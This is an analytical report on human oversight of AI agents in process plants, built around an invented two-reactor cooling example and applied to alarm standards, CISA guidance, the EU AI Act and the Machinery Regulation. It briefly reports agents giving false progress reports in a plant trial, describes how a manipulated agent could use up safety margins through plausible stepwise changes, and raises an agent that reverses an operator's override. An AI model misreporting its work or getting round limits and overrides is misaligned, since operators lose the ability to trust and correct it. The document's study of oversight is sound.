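This is a mode error, which *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes as an action that would suit one configuration of a device but is taken when the device is in another. The chapter appears in the second edition of a book that Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) first published as *Behind Human Error*. It treats mode error as a breakdown of the whole human-machine system. The error requires the user to lose track of the mode and the machine to interpret the same input differently in different modes.

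Such errors come from mode confusion, and the best-known examples are from aircraft. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots of that model used one knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. The display window showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for 3,300 feet per minute. At the aircraft's speed, a 3.3-degree angle would have meant a descent of about 800 feet per minute, roughly a quarter of that rate. The investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but a mix-up between the two modes was among their main explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate.

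David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied how pilots lost track of this kind of automation. Chambers (2026) wanted to banish the word "mode", arguing that what industry calls a mode is "structurally identical to a state". In a May 2026 exchange on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Peter Ladkin replied that nobody can discuss autopilots without the word, and credited Woods and Sarter's analysis of the A320 autopilot with introducing the term "mode confusion".

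Chambers has a point about simple controllers, where little is lost by calling manual and automatic two states. With an agent, however, the difference between mode and state matters. Its mode may be "agent in control" all week, while its state includes every measurement, note and earlier conclusion it is working from. If the two-reactor plant adds "agent" to manual and automatic, each of two loops has three possible modes, which makes nine combinations. A trainer could demonstrate all nine in a morning, but nobody could demonstrate every state of the agent.

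An operator can therefore know the mode and still be badly wrong about what happens next. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) traces mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which lead operators to take inappropriate control actions. The paper adapts an existing hazard-analysis method to look for such problems where people and automated controllers interact. Its account fits agents better than a focus on mode labels does, because the operator's mental model has to include the agent's diagnosis of what is wrong with the plant.

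Airbus could improve its display because its engineers knew both modes and what each would do with the same number. The equivalent information for an agent is its current goal and diagnosis. US nuclear guidance on automation already calls for showing the goal as well as the mode. A process plant that did the same would go beyond anything in IEC 63303's headings and definitions, but would not contradict them.

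### Plans that change while they run

An interface can show what an agent will do next by displaying its plan. IEC's sample logic and procedure displays suit automation that engineers have written beforehand. For a reactor startup, the display can list every step, mark the current one and show the condition for moving to the next. An engineer has reviewed the steps, and the operator may have practiced them.

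ISA-106, a separate ISA standard for automating procedures, defines two styles of control. Sequence-based control moves through steps, while state-based control moves a unit between defined states. The standard reserves state-based control for designs that cover everything from startup to shutdown and never have more than one step active at a time within a module. Both styles depend on someone having defined the steps or states.

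The agent in the two-reactor plant might instead write this plan at 10:00:

1. Move 30 m³/h of cooling water from B to A.
2. Wait ten minutes.
3. If A is below 80 °C, raise its feed by 5%.
4. Ask maintenance to check B's sensor.

A procedure display could easily show this list. But at 10:10, A is still at 80.5 °C, so the agent deletes step 3 and decides to take another 10 m³/h from B. An operator who looked at the screen at 10:05 and left to deal with something else now has an outdated idea of the plan. With a written procedure, operators can reliably find out what comes next by reading ahead.

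The owner could make the agent's plan more like a procedure by requiring the agent to finish or cancel one plan before starting another, or to highlight each revision and wait two minutes before acting on it. Engineers could also write and test a library of steps, such as "transfer cooling water", and let the agent choose only their order. Each step would then fit within the existing standards. The agent would still choose based on its own diagnosis, though, so it could carry out a tested transfer correctly and still take water that B needed.

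The display would also need a record of the commands that reached the controllers, because the agent generates the text of both its plan and its progress reports, and that text may not match those commands. Agents gave false reports in a Korean plant trial. Such a mismatch is much less likely with fixed logic, because a procedure display normally takes its progress marks from the running logic.

So the standards permit a display of the agent's plan, and their general clauses on display design apply to it. The titles of the sample displays and ISA-106's two styles give no guidance on a plan that changes halfway through. Experiments on automation transparency have examined whether operators benefit from seeing such reasoning.

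### Can a wrong belief be an alarm?

The plant's high-temperature alarm sounds 12 minutes after the water transfer, but the mistake that causes it happens before the transfer. An alarm for the mistake itself would be useful.

A simple objection is that an alarm needs a condition that some instrument or program can test, and nothing in the plant can detect that the agent's belief about B's sensor is wrong. The agent would not hold the belief if it knew it was wrong. The belief also seems to fall outside the alarm definition, because it is not obviously equipment and the process is still within its limits at minute 0.

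But a program can compare the temperature the agent is using, 80 °C, with the sensor reading of 84 °C. Either the sensor or the agent is faulty, and either fault matters when someone is about to cut the reactor's cooling by 30%. An alarm on the 4 °C difference does not have to identify which is wrong. Even if the agent is right, a badly wrong temperature sensor on a reactor that gives off heat is an equipment malfunction that the operator should know about.

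The agent's forecast provides another test. Suppose the agent expects its calculated temperature for B to settle at 84 °C or lower after B loses the water. Rising at 0.5 °C a minute, the calculated temperature passes 84 °C after eight minutes, when the true temperature is 88 °C. The process has then deviated from the agent's forecast but has not yet passed any limit that the plant's engineers set.

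| Condition for the alarm | When it sounds | Time left before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and agent differ by more than 3 °C | Minute 0 or earlier | At least 22 minutes |
| Temperature passes the agent's forecast | Minute 8 | 14 minutes |
| Sensor reading reaches 90 °C | Minute 12 | 10 minutes |
| Agent's corrected figure reaches 90 °C | Minute 20 | 2 minutes |

The disagreement alarm would probably pass rationalization, the review in which a team justifies each alarm. Its likely causes are a faulty sensor or a faulty diagnosis, and the consequence is a cooling decision based on the wrong temperature. The operator can return both flows to 100 m³/h and compare the sensor with another thermometer. If extra cooling needs four minutes to stop the rise, the operator has 18 minutes to detect, diagnose and respond, compared with six after the ordinary alarm.

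Alarm systems have long been able to compare two values or a device's expected and actual positions. The 2020 draft of the current alarm standard, IEC 62682, also has headings for model-based alarming and for programmatic changes to alarm attributes. The second heading is relevant if an agent's corrected temperature replaces the sensor reading in an alarm, which is the dangerous case in the last row of the table. The draft has no heading for AI diagnoses, but a plant could reasonably bring both new alarms under the general process.

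The number of alarms is a more serious difficulty. If an agent watches 200 instruments and revises its judgment of each one once a day, alerting the operator to every change would add 200 alarms a day. ISA-18.2's figure of one alarm per ten minutes comes to 144 a day for the whole console. Most of the extra alarms would concern small corrections that affect nothing. The owner could limit them to cases where the agent is about to change a setpoint based on a corrected reading, which would include reactor B and exclude a drifting thermometer on a storage tank.

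Other beliefs cannot be compared with a measurement. If the agent concludes that the feed is stronger than the last laboratory sample showed, there may be no measurement of the feed's strength until the next sample. The agent's forecast of how the reactor will behave can still prove wrong, but only after the reactor has begun to respond. The forecast can also be correct when the belief behind it is wrong. For example, the reactor may warm by the expected amount because of scale, when the agent attributed the warming to the feed.

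An agent's wrong belief therefore cannot itself be an alarm, but a mismatch between that belief and a measurement can be, as can a failed forecast, if it needs a timely response. The alarm standards cover these cases in general terms and leave the thresholds to the owner. A plant could conform without these alarms if its owner never thought to specify them.

### Tasks, tests and changes

Whoever decides to add those alarms has to recognize that the operator's job now includes checking the agent's diagnosis. The operator used to divide the cooling water between A and B but now judges the agent's division, a task that did not exist when the team wrote the original task analysis.

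This gives defenders of the standard their best answer to most of the gaps. If the team repeats the analysis and lists "decide whether the agent's diagnosis is sound" as a task, the display has to show the diagnosis and its evidence. The screen described at the start of this section would fail validation in that case, but it would pass if the team listed only "monitor both flows". Two plants could therefore follow the standard carefully and reach opposite results.

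Agents are also harder to test than conventional control logic. If an interlock closes the feed valve when the cooling pump stops, it will do so again under the same conditions, barring a hardware fault. Engineers can't test every combination of inputs to a complicated control program, but they can inspect its logic and choose tests that cover each branch. An agent has no comparable list of branches, so engineers have to rely more on testing a sample of scenarios.

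Suppose they run an agent through 100 simulated scenarios and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of 100 clean results is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

This probability stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3%, so the test is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of nearly 3%. The model in Rosenthal's simulated distillation column could write setpoints every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An agent working at that pace with a 3% error rate would make eight or nine wrong decisions a day. Ruling out more than one error a day at the same confidence level would take about 860 scenarios in a row without an error. Many of the errors might be harmless, but the calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble the real plant and that the agent doesn't change.

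It may not stay the same for long.

| What changes | Who changes it | Would an ordinary change review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | The supplier | Yes, if the supplier announces the update |
| The agent's standing instruction | An engineer | Yes, if the site treats it as part of the configuration |
| The range of setpoints it may write | An engineer | Yes |
| A maintenance note that it can read | A technician | Probably not |
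| Its choice between two plausible answers | Nobody | No |

The maintenance note is the most awkward case. A technician might correctly write that B's sensor read high last spring and that a colleague replaced it. If the agent gives too much weight to the old fault, it may start to distrust a good sensor. This can happen with no change to the plant, the model or the screens, and no company reviews every maintenance note as a modification to the control system.

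IEC leaves the change-management procedure to the owner, who can use it to handle most changes to an agent. The owner can keep the model version fixed, record the standing instruction, and repeat a standard set of scenarios before accepting a change to either. The IEC life cycle also treats validation as continuing, so the owner could repeat the scenarios every month to catch the effects of new notes. If the agent's behavior changes, operators may need new training even though their displays look the same.

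Each requirement in ISA's procedure standard states who must implement it. A similar arrangement would suit agents, because the plant owner controls the notes and limits, while a software vendor may control the instruction and another company may control the model. The general duty to manage changes covers the agent, but neither the definitions nor the clause headings in IEC 63303 indicate how many scenarios are enough or when a change in the agent's information counts as a change to the system.

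### Two agents and one water supply

Testing becomes harder still when each reactor has its own agent. Suppose agent A requests 130 m³/h of cooling water and agent B requests 110, but the plant has only 200. Several rules for dividing the water would produce a permitted result.

| Rule | Flow to A | Flow to B |
|---|---|---|
| A has priority | 130 m³/h | 70 m³/h |
| B has priority | 90 m³/h | 110 m³/h |
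| Both give up the same amount | 110 m³/h | 90 m³/h |
| Both give up the same percentage | 108 m³/h | 92 m³/h |

The standard display would show only the resulting flows. An operator who saw 110 and 90 would not know that each agent had requested 20 m³/h more. Flows of 130 and 70 would be even more ambiguous, since the same flows followed the single agent's mistake about B's sensor. They could mean that A has priority, that B has cooling to spare, or that someone thinks it does.

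Ordinary control systems already handle a simple form of this competition. In override control, two controllers each calculate an opening for the same valve, a selector passes on the higher or lower figure, and the operator can see which controller is setting the valve. This works well because the selection rule is fixed and each controller's output has an obvious cause, such as high pressure. Agents that negotiate, like those Poudel and colleagues tested on shared generators and batteries, may also exchange arguments, make offers and revise their positions.

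The general principles of IEC 63303 are still useful. A Level 1 display can show that total demand is 240 m³/h and supply is 200 m³/h. A Level 2 display can show what each agent requested, what it received and which rule decided the allocation. If the shortfall could soon cause a shutdown, it can trigger an alarm. But a designer would have to work out most of the Level 2 display without guidance from the standard.

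The standard's headings and definitions don't cover ranking competing requests, showing an unfinished negotiation, or letting the operator settle a dispute, so there is no existing guidance to adapt.

A display of requests would also miss the important case in which both agents had read the note about B's old sensor. Agent B might then ask for only 70 m³/h, and there would be no conflict to show. The operator would learn more from seeing the temperature each agent had used for reactor B, 80 °C in both cases, next to the sensor reading of 84 °C.

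## What newer AI rules and draft standards add

The interface and alarm standards contain no provisions written for AI agents. Security agencies, EU lawmakers and standards committees have since produced rules or drafts that address AI directly. None is an interface standard, so the question here is whether they would change what the operator sees while reactor B warms up.

A requirement such as "every setpoint the agent writes shall appear with its reason within five seconds" is testable because an inspector can check the display with a stopwatch. "Operators shall be able to understand the agent" is only an aim. Designers can pursue it in many ways, and two inspectors may disagree about whether they have succeeded.

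### Guidance from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance for companies that own or run critical infrastructure. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote the guidance with seven other agencies, including those of Germany and Britain, and published it on 3 December 2025.

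The guidance covers AI agents and language models. But its overview of typical uses places predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business offices, where they work on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that writes cooling setpoints is therefore within the guidance's scope but is not one of the typical uses it describes.

CISA's firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. Safety here means preventing physical harm. In the two-reactor plant, this advice clearly rules out letting the agent decide whether to shut down reactor B at 95 °C. It is less clear whether the advice covers the agent's decision to transfer 30 m³/h of cooling water, which is meant to use the water better but pushes B toward its shutdown.

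CISA urges caution when AI influences control directly, because problems can grow before operators notice them, and recommends limiting such control when no person is involved. Where AI updates control logic, CISA suggests points at which a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state. Writing a setpoint doesn't change the control logic, so this last suggestion doesn't strictly apply to it. An owner could still extend it to setpoints by requiring approval for any cut in cooling of more than 20%, which would have required approval for the agent's 30% cut. NSA (2025), summarizing the guidance for the US National Security Agency, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", but the owner still has to decide whether such a cut is one.

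An approval step lets the operator refuse a request. Whether the operator sees a reason to refuse depends on what the request shows, which CISA does not specify.

The most testable item is CISA's recommendation to log AI decisions under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. An auditor can look up the change to B's setpoint and check whether the entry names the agent. The separate identity also means the company doesn't have to classify the agent as an operator or a controller, at least in the log. But the log is for compliance and later investigation, so it need not change anything on the operator's screen.

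CISA's suggestion about HMI views is weaker. It comes in an example about predictive maintenance software that can read plant data but not write anything. Staff would track the software's performance and check for unusual outputs through dashboards, charts or metrics, "ideally" within the existing HMI views. For an agent with a good record, these displays could show excellent figures throughout the 22 minutes in which it was wrong about B's sensor.

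Another example, a fictional business case for predicting generator failures, limits data traffic to 80% of the network's bandwidth and aims for 25% less downtime. It requires false alarms to be "rare" but sets no numerical limit on how many the operator may receive.

CISA also recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for making the switch. But if someone switches off the agent five minutes after the transfer, the flow controllers will keep the last setpoints they received, and reactor B will still shut down at minute 22. A useful fallback would also restore a known pair of setpoints, such as 100 m³/h for each reactor.

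In its guidance, CISA encourages companies to ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached them. But it describes explanation tools as aids for AI developers and says it is an open question whether they would be adequate for OT. That is a reasonable summary of the uncertainty, though it gives an owner little basis for specifying a display. CISA also says that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. The three it lists, all from the European standards body ETSI, concern the security of AI systems and their data.

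### When the EU's oversight rule applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, is binding law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, which here would be the plant owner.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

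A plant agent can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry can cover a power station or a waterworks, but not an ordinary chemical plant, however dangerous its reactors are. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires an outside assessment. The laws cover pressure equipment, so an agent that protects a reactor vessel could be high-risk.

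Both ways usually depend on the term "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The regulation's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or performance optimization. A component without a safety function still counts as a safety component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

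At a waterworks, an agent that doses chlorine to keep the drinking water safe probably has a safety function, while one that chooses which pumps to run to save electricity probably does not. But if the second agent's mistakes could leave a hospital without water, its provider might struggle to argue that its failure endangers nobody.

The same argument would arise over the two-reactor agent if it worked in a sector the Act covers. Its provider would describe it as an optimizer and point out that the automatic shutdown protects reactor B whatever the agent does. A critic would reply that the agent's mistake makes that shutdown necessary, and that an abrupt shutdown has its own risks. The wording supports both sides to some extent.

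An owner who follows CISA's advice and keeps the agent away from safety decisions also makes it less likely that Article 14 applies, even though the agent may still routinely write setpoints.

Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU's stated reasons included delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities.

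A company that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change. Replacing its AI model might count, but a misleading maintenance note almost certainly would not, even though the note could change the agent's behavior more.

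### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the system to enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The table applies these requirements to the two-reactor plant as if the Act covered it.

| The overseer must be able to | In the two-reactor plant | Can an inspector check it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent can misjudge a sensor, and notice when it does | Partly |
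| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Keep questioning an agent that is usually right | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | Realize that the 70 m³/h rests on a belief about B's sensor | Only by testing people |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Restore 100 m³/h to each reactor | Yes |
| Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the agent without leaving B short of water | Yes, once someone defines the safe state |

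The last two rows describe functions that a tester can try out, but even these need more detail than the Act provides. Article 14 does not specify how long an override must last, so an agent that reversed the operator's change five minutes later might still pass.

The first three rows depend on what people notice and understand. Article 14 does not require the display to show a goal, a diagnosis, a forecast or a reason, so a provider could try to comply with a good diagnostic screen, or with a manual, a training course and a stop button.

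*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight actually works. The choice would make a large difference at this plant. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in ten minutes that the plant has a stop button, an override and a page of warnings. An experimenter would put operators in a simulator, have the agent misjudge B's sensor, and count how many operators restored the cooling before the alarm at minute 12.

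The experiment is much more informative, but a small one proves little. If 20 operators take part and all 20 catch the mistake, the true failure rate could still be almost 14% at the 95% confidence level, by the same calculation as for the agent's own tests. A regulator would also have to set a pass mark, because Article 14 doesn't contain one.

### Machinery that has to explain its plans

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer to requiring a display of the agent's reasoning. It applies from 20 January 2027 and mainly binds manufacturers, including companies that build machinery for their own use.

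A passage in the regulation's Annex III (not the AI Act's Annex III) covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers should adapt such machinery to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

For the two-reactor plant, that would mean the AI agent announcing the cooling-water transfer beforehand and giving the supposed sensor error as the reason. The headings and definitions in IEC 63303 include no such requirement. The Machinery Regulation also defines operators broadly enough to include people who install, clean or repair a machine, so a technician working on a pump would also need to know what the agent plans to do.

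The duty to communicate planned actions is limited, however. It is one of seven principles that the manufacturer must take into account under an ergonomics requirement to eliminate or minimize the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. The annex sets no deadline for the message, no minimum content for the "why" and no test of whether operators understand it. An inspector could fail a machine that communicated nothing, but would have trouble failing one that displayed "Optimizing cooling" before every change.

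Another principle on the same list is to avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. That fits poorly with a job of watching an agent for a whole shift in case it makes a mistake.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving" in its general definitions or in those of Annex III, so it is also unclear which agents the term covers. An agent that keeps learning while it runs would easily qualify. A language-model agent usually runs on a fixed model, so its supplier could argue that nothing evolves. But the agent's behavior does change as it reads new notes and trends, and the annex refers to behavior as well as logic.

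A chemical plant also may not count as a machine. The regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts that has a drive system and at least one moving part. Pumps and stirrers qualify, and so do several machines arranged to work as a whole. Including two reactors, their pipes and an agent that divides the cooling water would stretch the definition.

Some of the regulation's more traditional provisions are easier to test. If a machine has several control modes that need different protective measures or working procedures, it must have a selector or equivalent, with each position clearly identifiable and corresponding to one mode. If "agent" were such a mode, it would need its own position. When one control device performs several actions, the machine must clearly display which one the device will perform. The regulation does not cover aircraft, but the Airbus A320's descent knob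 shows why this matters.

Control systems for self-evolving machinery must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at all times. Giving B 70 m³/h would not breach the first rule, because dividing the water is the agent's task. The manufacturer must make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year. The record is meant to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for it, so the regulation gives the operator no right to see it during an upset.

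Before the July amendments, AI that served as a safety component in a machine could come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendments took such AI out of the direct scope of Article 14 of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organization that works on occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission could add a more precise display requirement, but the amending regulation only obliges it to reflect the AI Act's requirements, which are general.

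Where an agent works and what it is for therefore determine which oversight or communication rule applies.

| Agent | Main EU rule on oversight or communication | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation, with added AI requirements | From 20 January 2027; additions by 2 August 2028 |
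| Self-evolving control of a machine, with no safety function | Machinery Regulation's ergonomics section | From 20 January 2027 |
| Optimizer for a chemical process that is neither a machine nor a safety component | None of these | – |

The two-reactor agent fits the last row best. That is an inconvenient result, since its mistake is the one this example was built around.

### IEC's planned standards for industrial agents

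The IEC has started work on IEC 63718, a series specifically for industrial agents. The series belongs to working group 31 of TC 65, the IEC committee for industrial measurement, control and automation. Legat (2026) reported in a 23 June presentation, *Autonomous Agents in Control*, that only the part on fundamentals was under way and all the others were in preparation.

IEC's *Agents in industrial automation* describes the proposed first part. It is meant to help people who develop or use industrial software decide whether to use a system of several agents. It would also explain what agents are and how to build such systems methodically. A common vocabulary would be useful because agents fit poorly into the existing definitions of an operator and a control system. But the proposed scope does not mention operators' displays, alarms or handovers of control.

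Legat's plan for later parts has headings for use cases, development, design patterns, and characteristics and quality indicators. The topics include levels of autonomy, the formation of temporary coalitions among agents, and performance indicators that treat the whole system as a black box. Such indicators could eventually provide a testable error rate without anyone having to inspect the agent's reasoning. The plan also lists "interfaces", which could equally mean connections between programs or screens for people.

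The series binds nobody while it is in draft, and once published it would be as voluntary as other IEC standards.

### General standards on human oversight

ISO and IEC also have a joint committee for AI, SC 42. Legat's slide lists it as "not yet considering agents", but the slide also lists TC 65 as having no working group on industrial agents, so it seems out of date. SC 42's 2022 vocabulary standard does define an AI agent. Its technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers controllability, including whether people can observe a system's state and how they take control from it. Another project, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. All three are for AI in general, so an engineer would still have to work out how they apply to a cooling-water display.

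European standards could have more legal force. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonized standard (one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing these standards. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

That standard may also matter to machine builders. Until the Commission lists AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those listed under the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules for high-risk AI. But because the standard would also have to suit AI that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, it is unlikely to specify whether an agent's estimate of 80 °C should appear next to a sensor reading of 84 °C.

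## Three views on what should be done

No rule or standard clearly requires the owner of the two-reactor plant to tell the operator why the agent moved the cooling water. People who work on such systems disagree about how much that matters. Some would set fixed limits on the agent and leave the screens mostly unchanged. Others want the screens to show the agent's reasoning. A third group doubts that a person watching any screen can be a reliable safeguard, and would change what the agent may do and how operators spend their shifts.

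### Fixed limits around the agent

Sinclair Koelemij is a risk consultant with more than 45 years in process automation. His *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026) starts from process-safety engineers' assumption that every part of a plant will eventually be wrong. A runaway reaction can take the same course whether an operator, a controller or an AI agent set it off, so he asks whether the process stays safe when the AI is wrong. He would let AI support control and optimization if its authority is "bounded, monitored, validated, and overridable". He would not let it change shutdown logic or trip settings, and he wants the protection layers to stay deterministic and separate from the AI.

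The invented plant illustrates the case for this. Reactor B's shutdown at 95 °C works whether or not anyone understands the agent, and it would work equally well if a tired operator had typed 70 instead of 100.

Vyas and colleagues apply the same idea in the validator that tests their agent's proposals. The plant determines which actions are acceptable, not the language model. A lightweight validator checks the proposal against the plant's structure, for example whether the named valve exists. A more computationally demanding one simulates the proposed change from the plant's current state. They recommend the simulation for setpoints, because a setpoint can be a valid number that the process cannot reach.

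If a validator ran a 15-minute simulation of the water transfer from the sensor reading, it would predict 91.5 °C for reactor B and could reject the change. If the simulation started from the agent's figure of 80 °C, it would predict 87.5 °C, and the validator might approve the change. The validator therefore needs the sensor reading as well as its own logic.

Limits can also apply equally to people and agents. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine through the same interlocks as the operator panels, so it cannot bypass a check by avoiding the screen. Similarly, the software company Imubit says its AI writes setpoints through the plant's existing control system and leaves the interlocks and the operator's override in place.

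If such limits hold, it is reasonable to ask what a new interface standard would add. Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation but giving his own opinions, stressed in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2026) that AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current standards for cybersecurity and functional safety. A new standard might also come too early. *From the Editor* (Bassett, 2025) quotes former ISA president Eric Cosman, who pointed out that standards take years to write and are supposed to recognize commonly accepted practices. With AI, those practices are still changing quickly.

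None of these people claims that the existing standards are enough. Cosman was asked whether AI standards existed, and Belliardi's list of missing standards includes ones for human involvement and for recording an agent's rationale. An owner who relied on limits alone would go further than any of them proposes.

Koelemij also describes how a manipulated agent could get around the limits by making a series of changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. Even without an attacker, a valid action can be a bad one. *OperAItor* (2026) presents an agent for handling faults in chemical processes. A proposed action first has to pass a check on whether the system can carry it out, but passing does not establish that the action will help.

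### The precedent of model-based optimizers

Operators were working with software that chooses setpoints long before language models existed. The main example is model predictive control (MPC), which the Encyclopedia of Systems and Control defines by its use of an explicit mathematical model to predict how the process will behave. At each interval, the controller looks for the series of moves that keeps the process within its limits and scores best on a formula chosen by engineers. It typically makes only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new readings.

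Suppose the invented plant had an optimizer whose job was to give A as much water as possible while keeping B at or below 89 °C for the next 20 minutes. B holds steady at 100 m³/h and warms by 0.5 °C a minute when it loses 30. If the effect is proportional, and the optimizer takes *w* m³/h from B, then

B's temperature after *t* minutes = 84 + (*w*/60) × *t*

After 20 minutes the temperature has risen by *w*/3, and the limit allows a rise of 5 °C, so the optimizer moves 15 m³/h. An operator doesn't need to do this calculation to work with the optimizer, and nobody could do it mentally in a real plant with dozens of variables. Operators can see the limits, watch the results and switch the optimizer off.

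By 2014, companies had installed close to 10,000 such controllers in oil refineries, petrochemical plants, paper mills and elsewhere, according to Joseph Lu's *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control* (2014). Lu worked for Honeywell, which sells these controllers. On this view, an agent that writes setpoints is one more program of that kind.

The comparison fails because the two treat evidence differently. The optimizer would take 27 m³/h from B if the sensor read 80 °C, but it cannot read an old maintenance note and conclude that a reading of 84 means 80. Some optimizers do reject or correct bad readings, using tests that engineers wrote beforehand. If the optimizer made a poor move, an engineer could rerun the calculation with the same reading, model and limits and get 15 again. Belliardi warns that AI systems can give different outputs for the same inputs, and that incidents involving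 them may not be reproducible.

MPC and AI agents also do different jobs. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that MPC "is not designed at all for abnormal situations". Vyas and colleagues want agents to handle abnormal situations, specifically faults that nobody listed in advance. Owners can therefore learn little from decades of experience with optimizers such as MPC about the conditions in which an agent would be most useful.

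The precedent also doesn't show that operators supervised optimizers well. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) describes a study of operators who had to follow these controllers through tables of numbers, and a display designed to help them. Someone who looked for better displays years later found only that one in the literature, according to *L1a Visualization Example*, a set of slides from the University of British Columbia.

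### Displays of what the agent believes

People who want the screen to show the agent's reasoning argue that operators cannot supervise the agent without seeing that reasoning. For example, an operator who knows that B's sensor is sound can use that knowledge only after learning that the agent is treating the sensor as unreliable.

Some of the support comes from inside the plants. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that an operator who sees something and cannot explain it "is obligated to turn it off". If he is right, an unexplained agent may not stay in service long enough to be useful. Writing for Honeywell, Russ Ford (2026) says in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that operators need to understand what an AI system is responsible for, what information it uses and the limits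 of its abilities. Liu and Xu (2025) argue more generally in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful control requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to have a working way to correct it.

In the same magazine article, Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, describes watching two operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. One had a broken fan belt on a cooler and realized that the plant's advanced controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could say only that the controller had cut her feed. The two differed in what they knew. Strobhar doesn't claim that a display caused the difference, but one might have told the second operator what the first had worked out.

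*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses an extreme case from aviation, the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX. Software that the pilots had never been told about pushed the nose down, so they could not have supervised it.

There is also some demand for new standards. ISA's position paper *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* lists the opacity of large models and a "lack of clear standards" among its concerns. It calls for comprehensive standards but doesn't specify what an operator's screen should show. Writing on AI agents in general comes closer to doing so. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats the interface as a means of governing agents, and one of its design patterns makes the agent's thoughts, plans and actions visible. In some of its examples, the user can edit the plan before the agent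 carries it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists questions an interface should answer, including why the agent made a decision, where the user should step in and whether the action can be undone.

For the water transfer, such a requirement might produce the following display.

| Item | Shown two minutes before the transfer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Free up cooling water so A can take 5% more feed |
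| Belief | B is at 80 °C, although its sensor reads 84 °C |
| Evidence for | Last spring's maintenance note and a rough heat calculation |
| Evidence against | The same note records that a colleague replaced the sensor |
| Uncertainty | No second thermometer has confirmed B's temperature |
| Next actions | Move 30 m³/h from B to A, then possibly 10 more |
| Forecast | B settles at 84 °C or lower by the agent's figure |
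| If the sensor is right | Alarm after 12 minutes, shutdown after 22 |
| Way back | One command restores 100 m³/h to each reactor |

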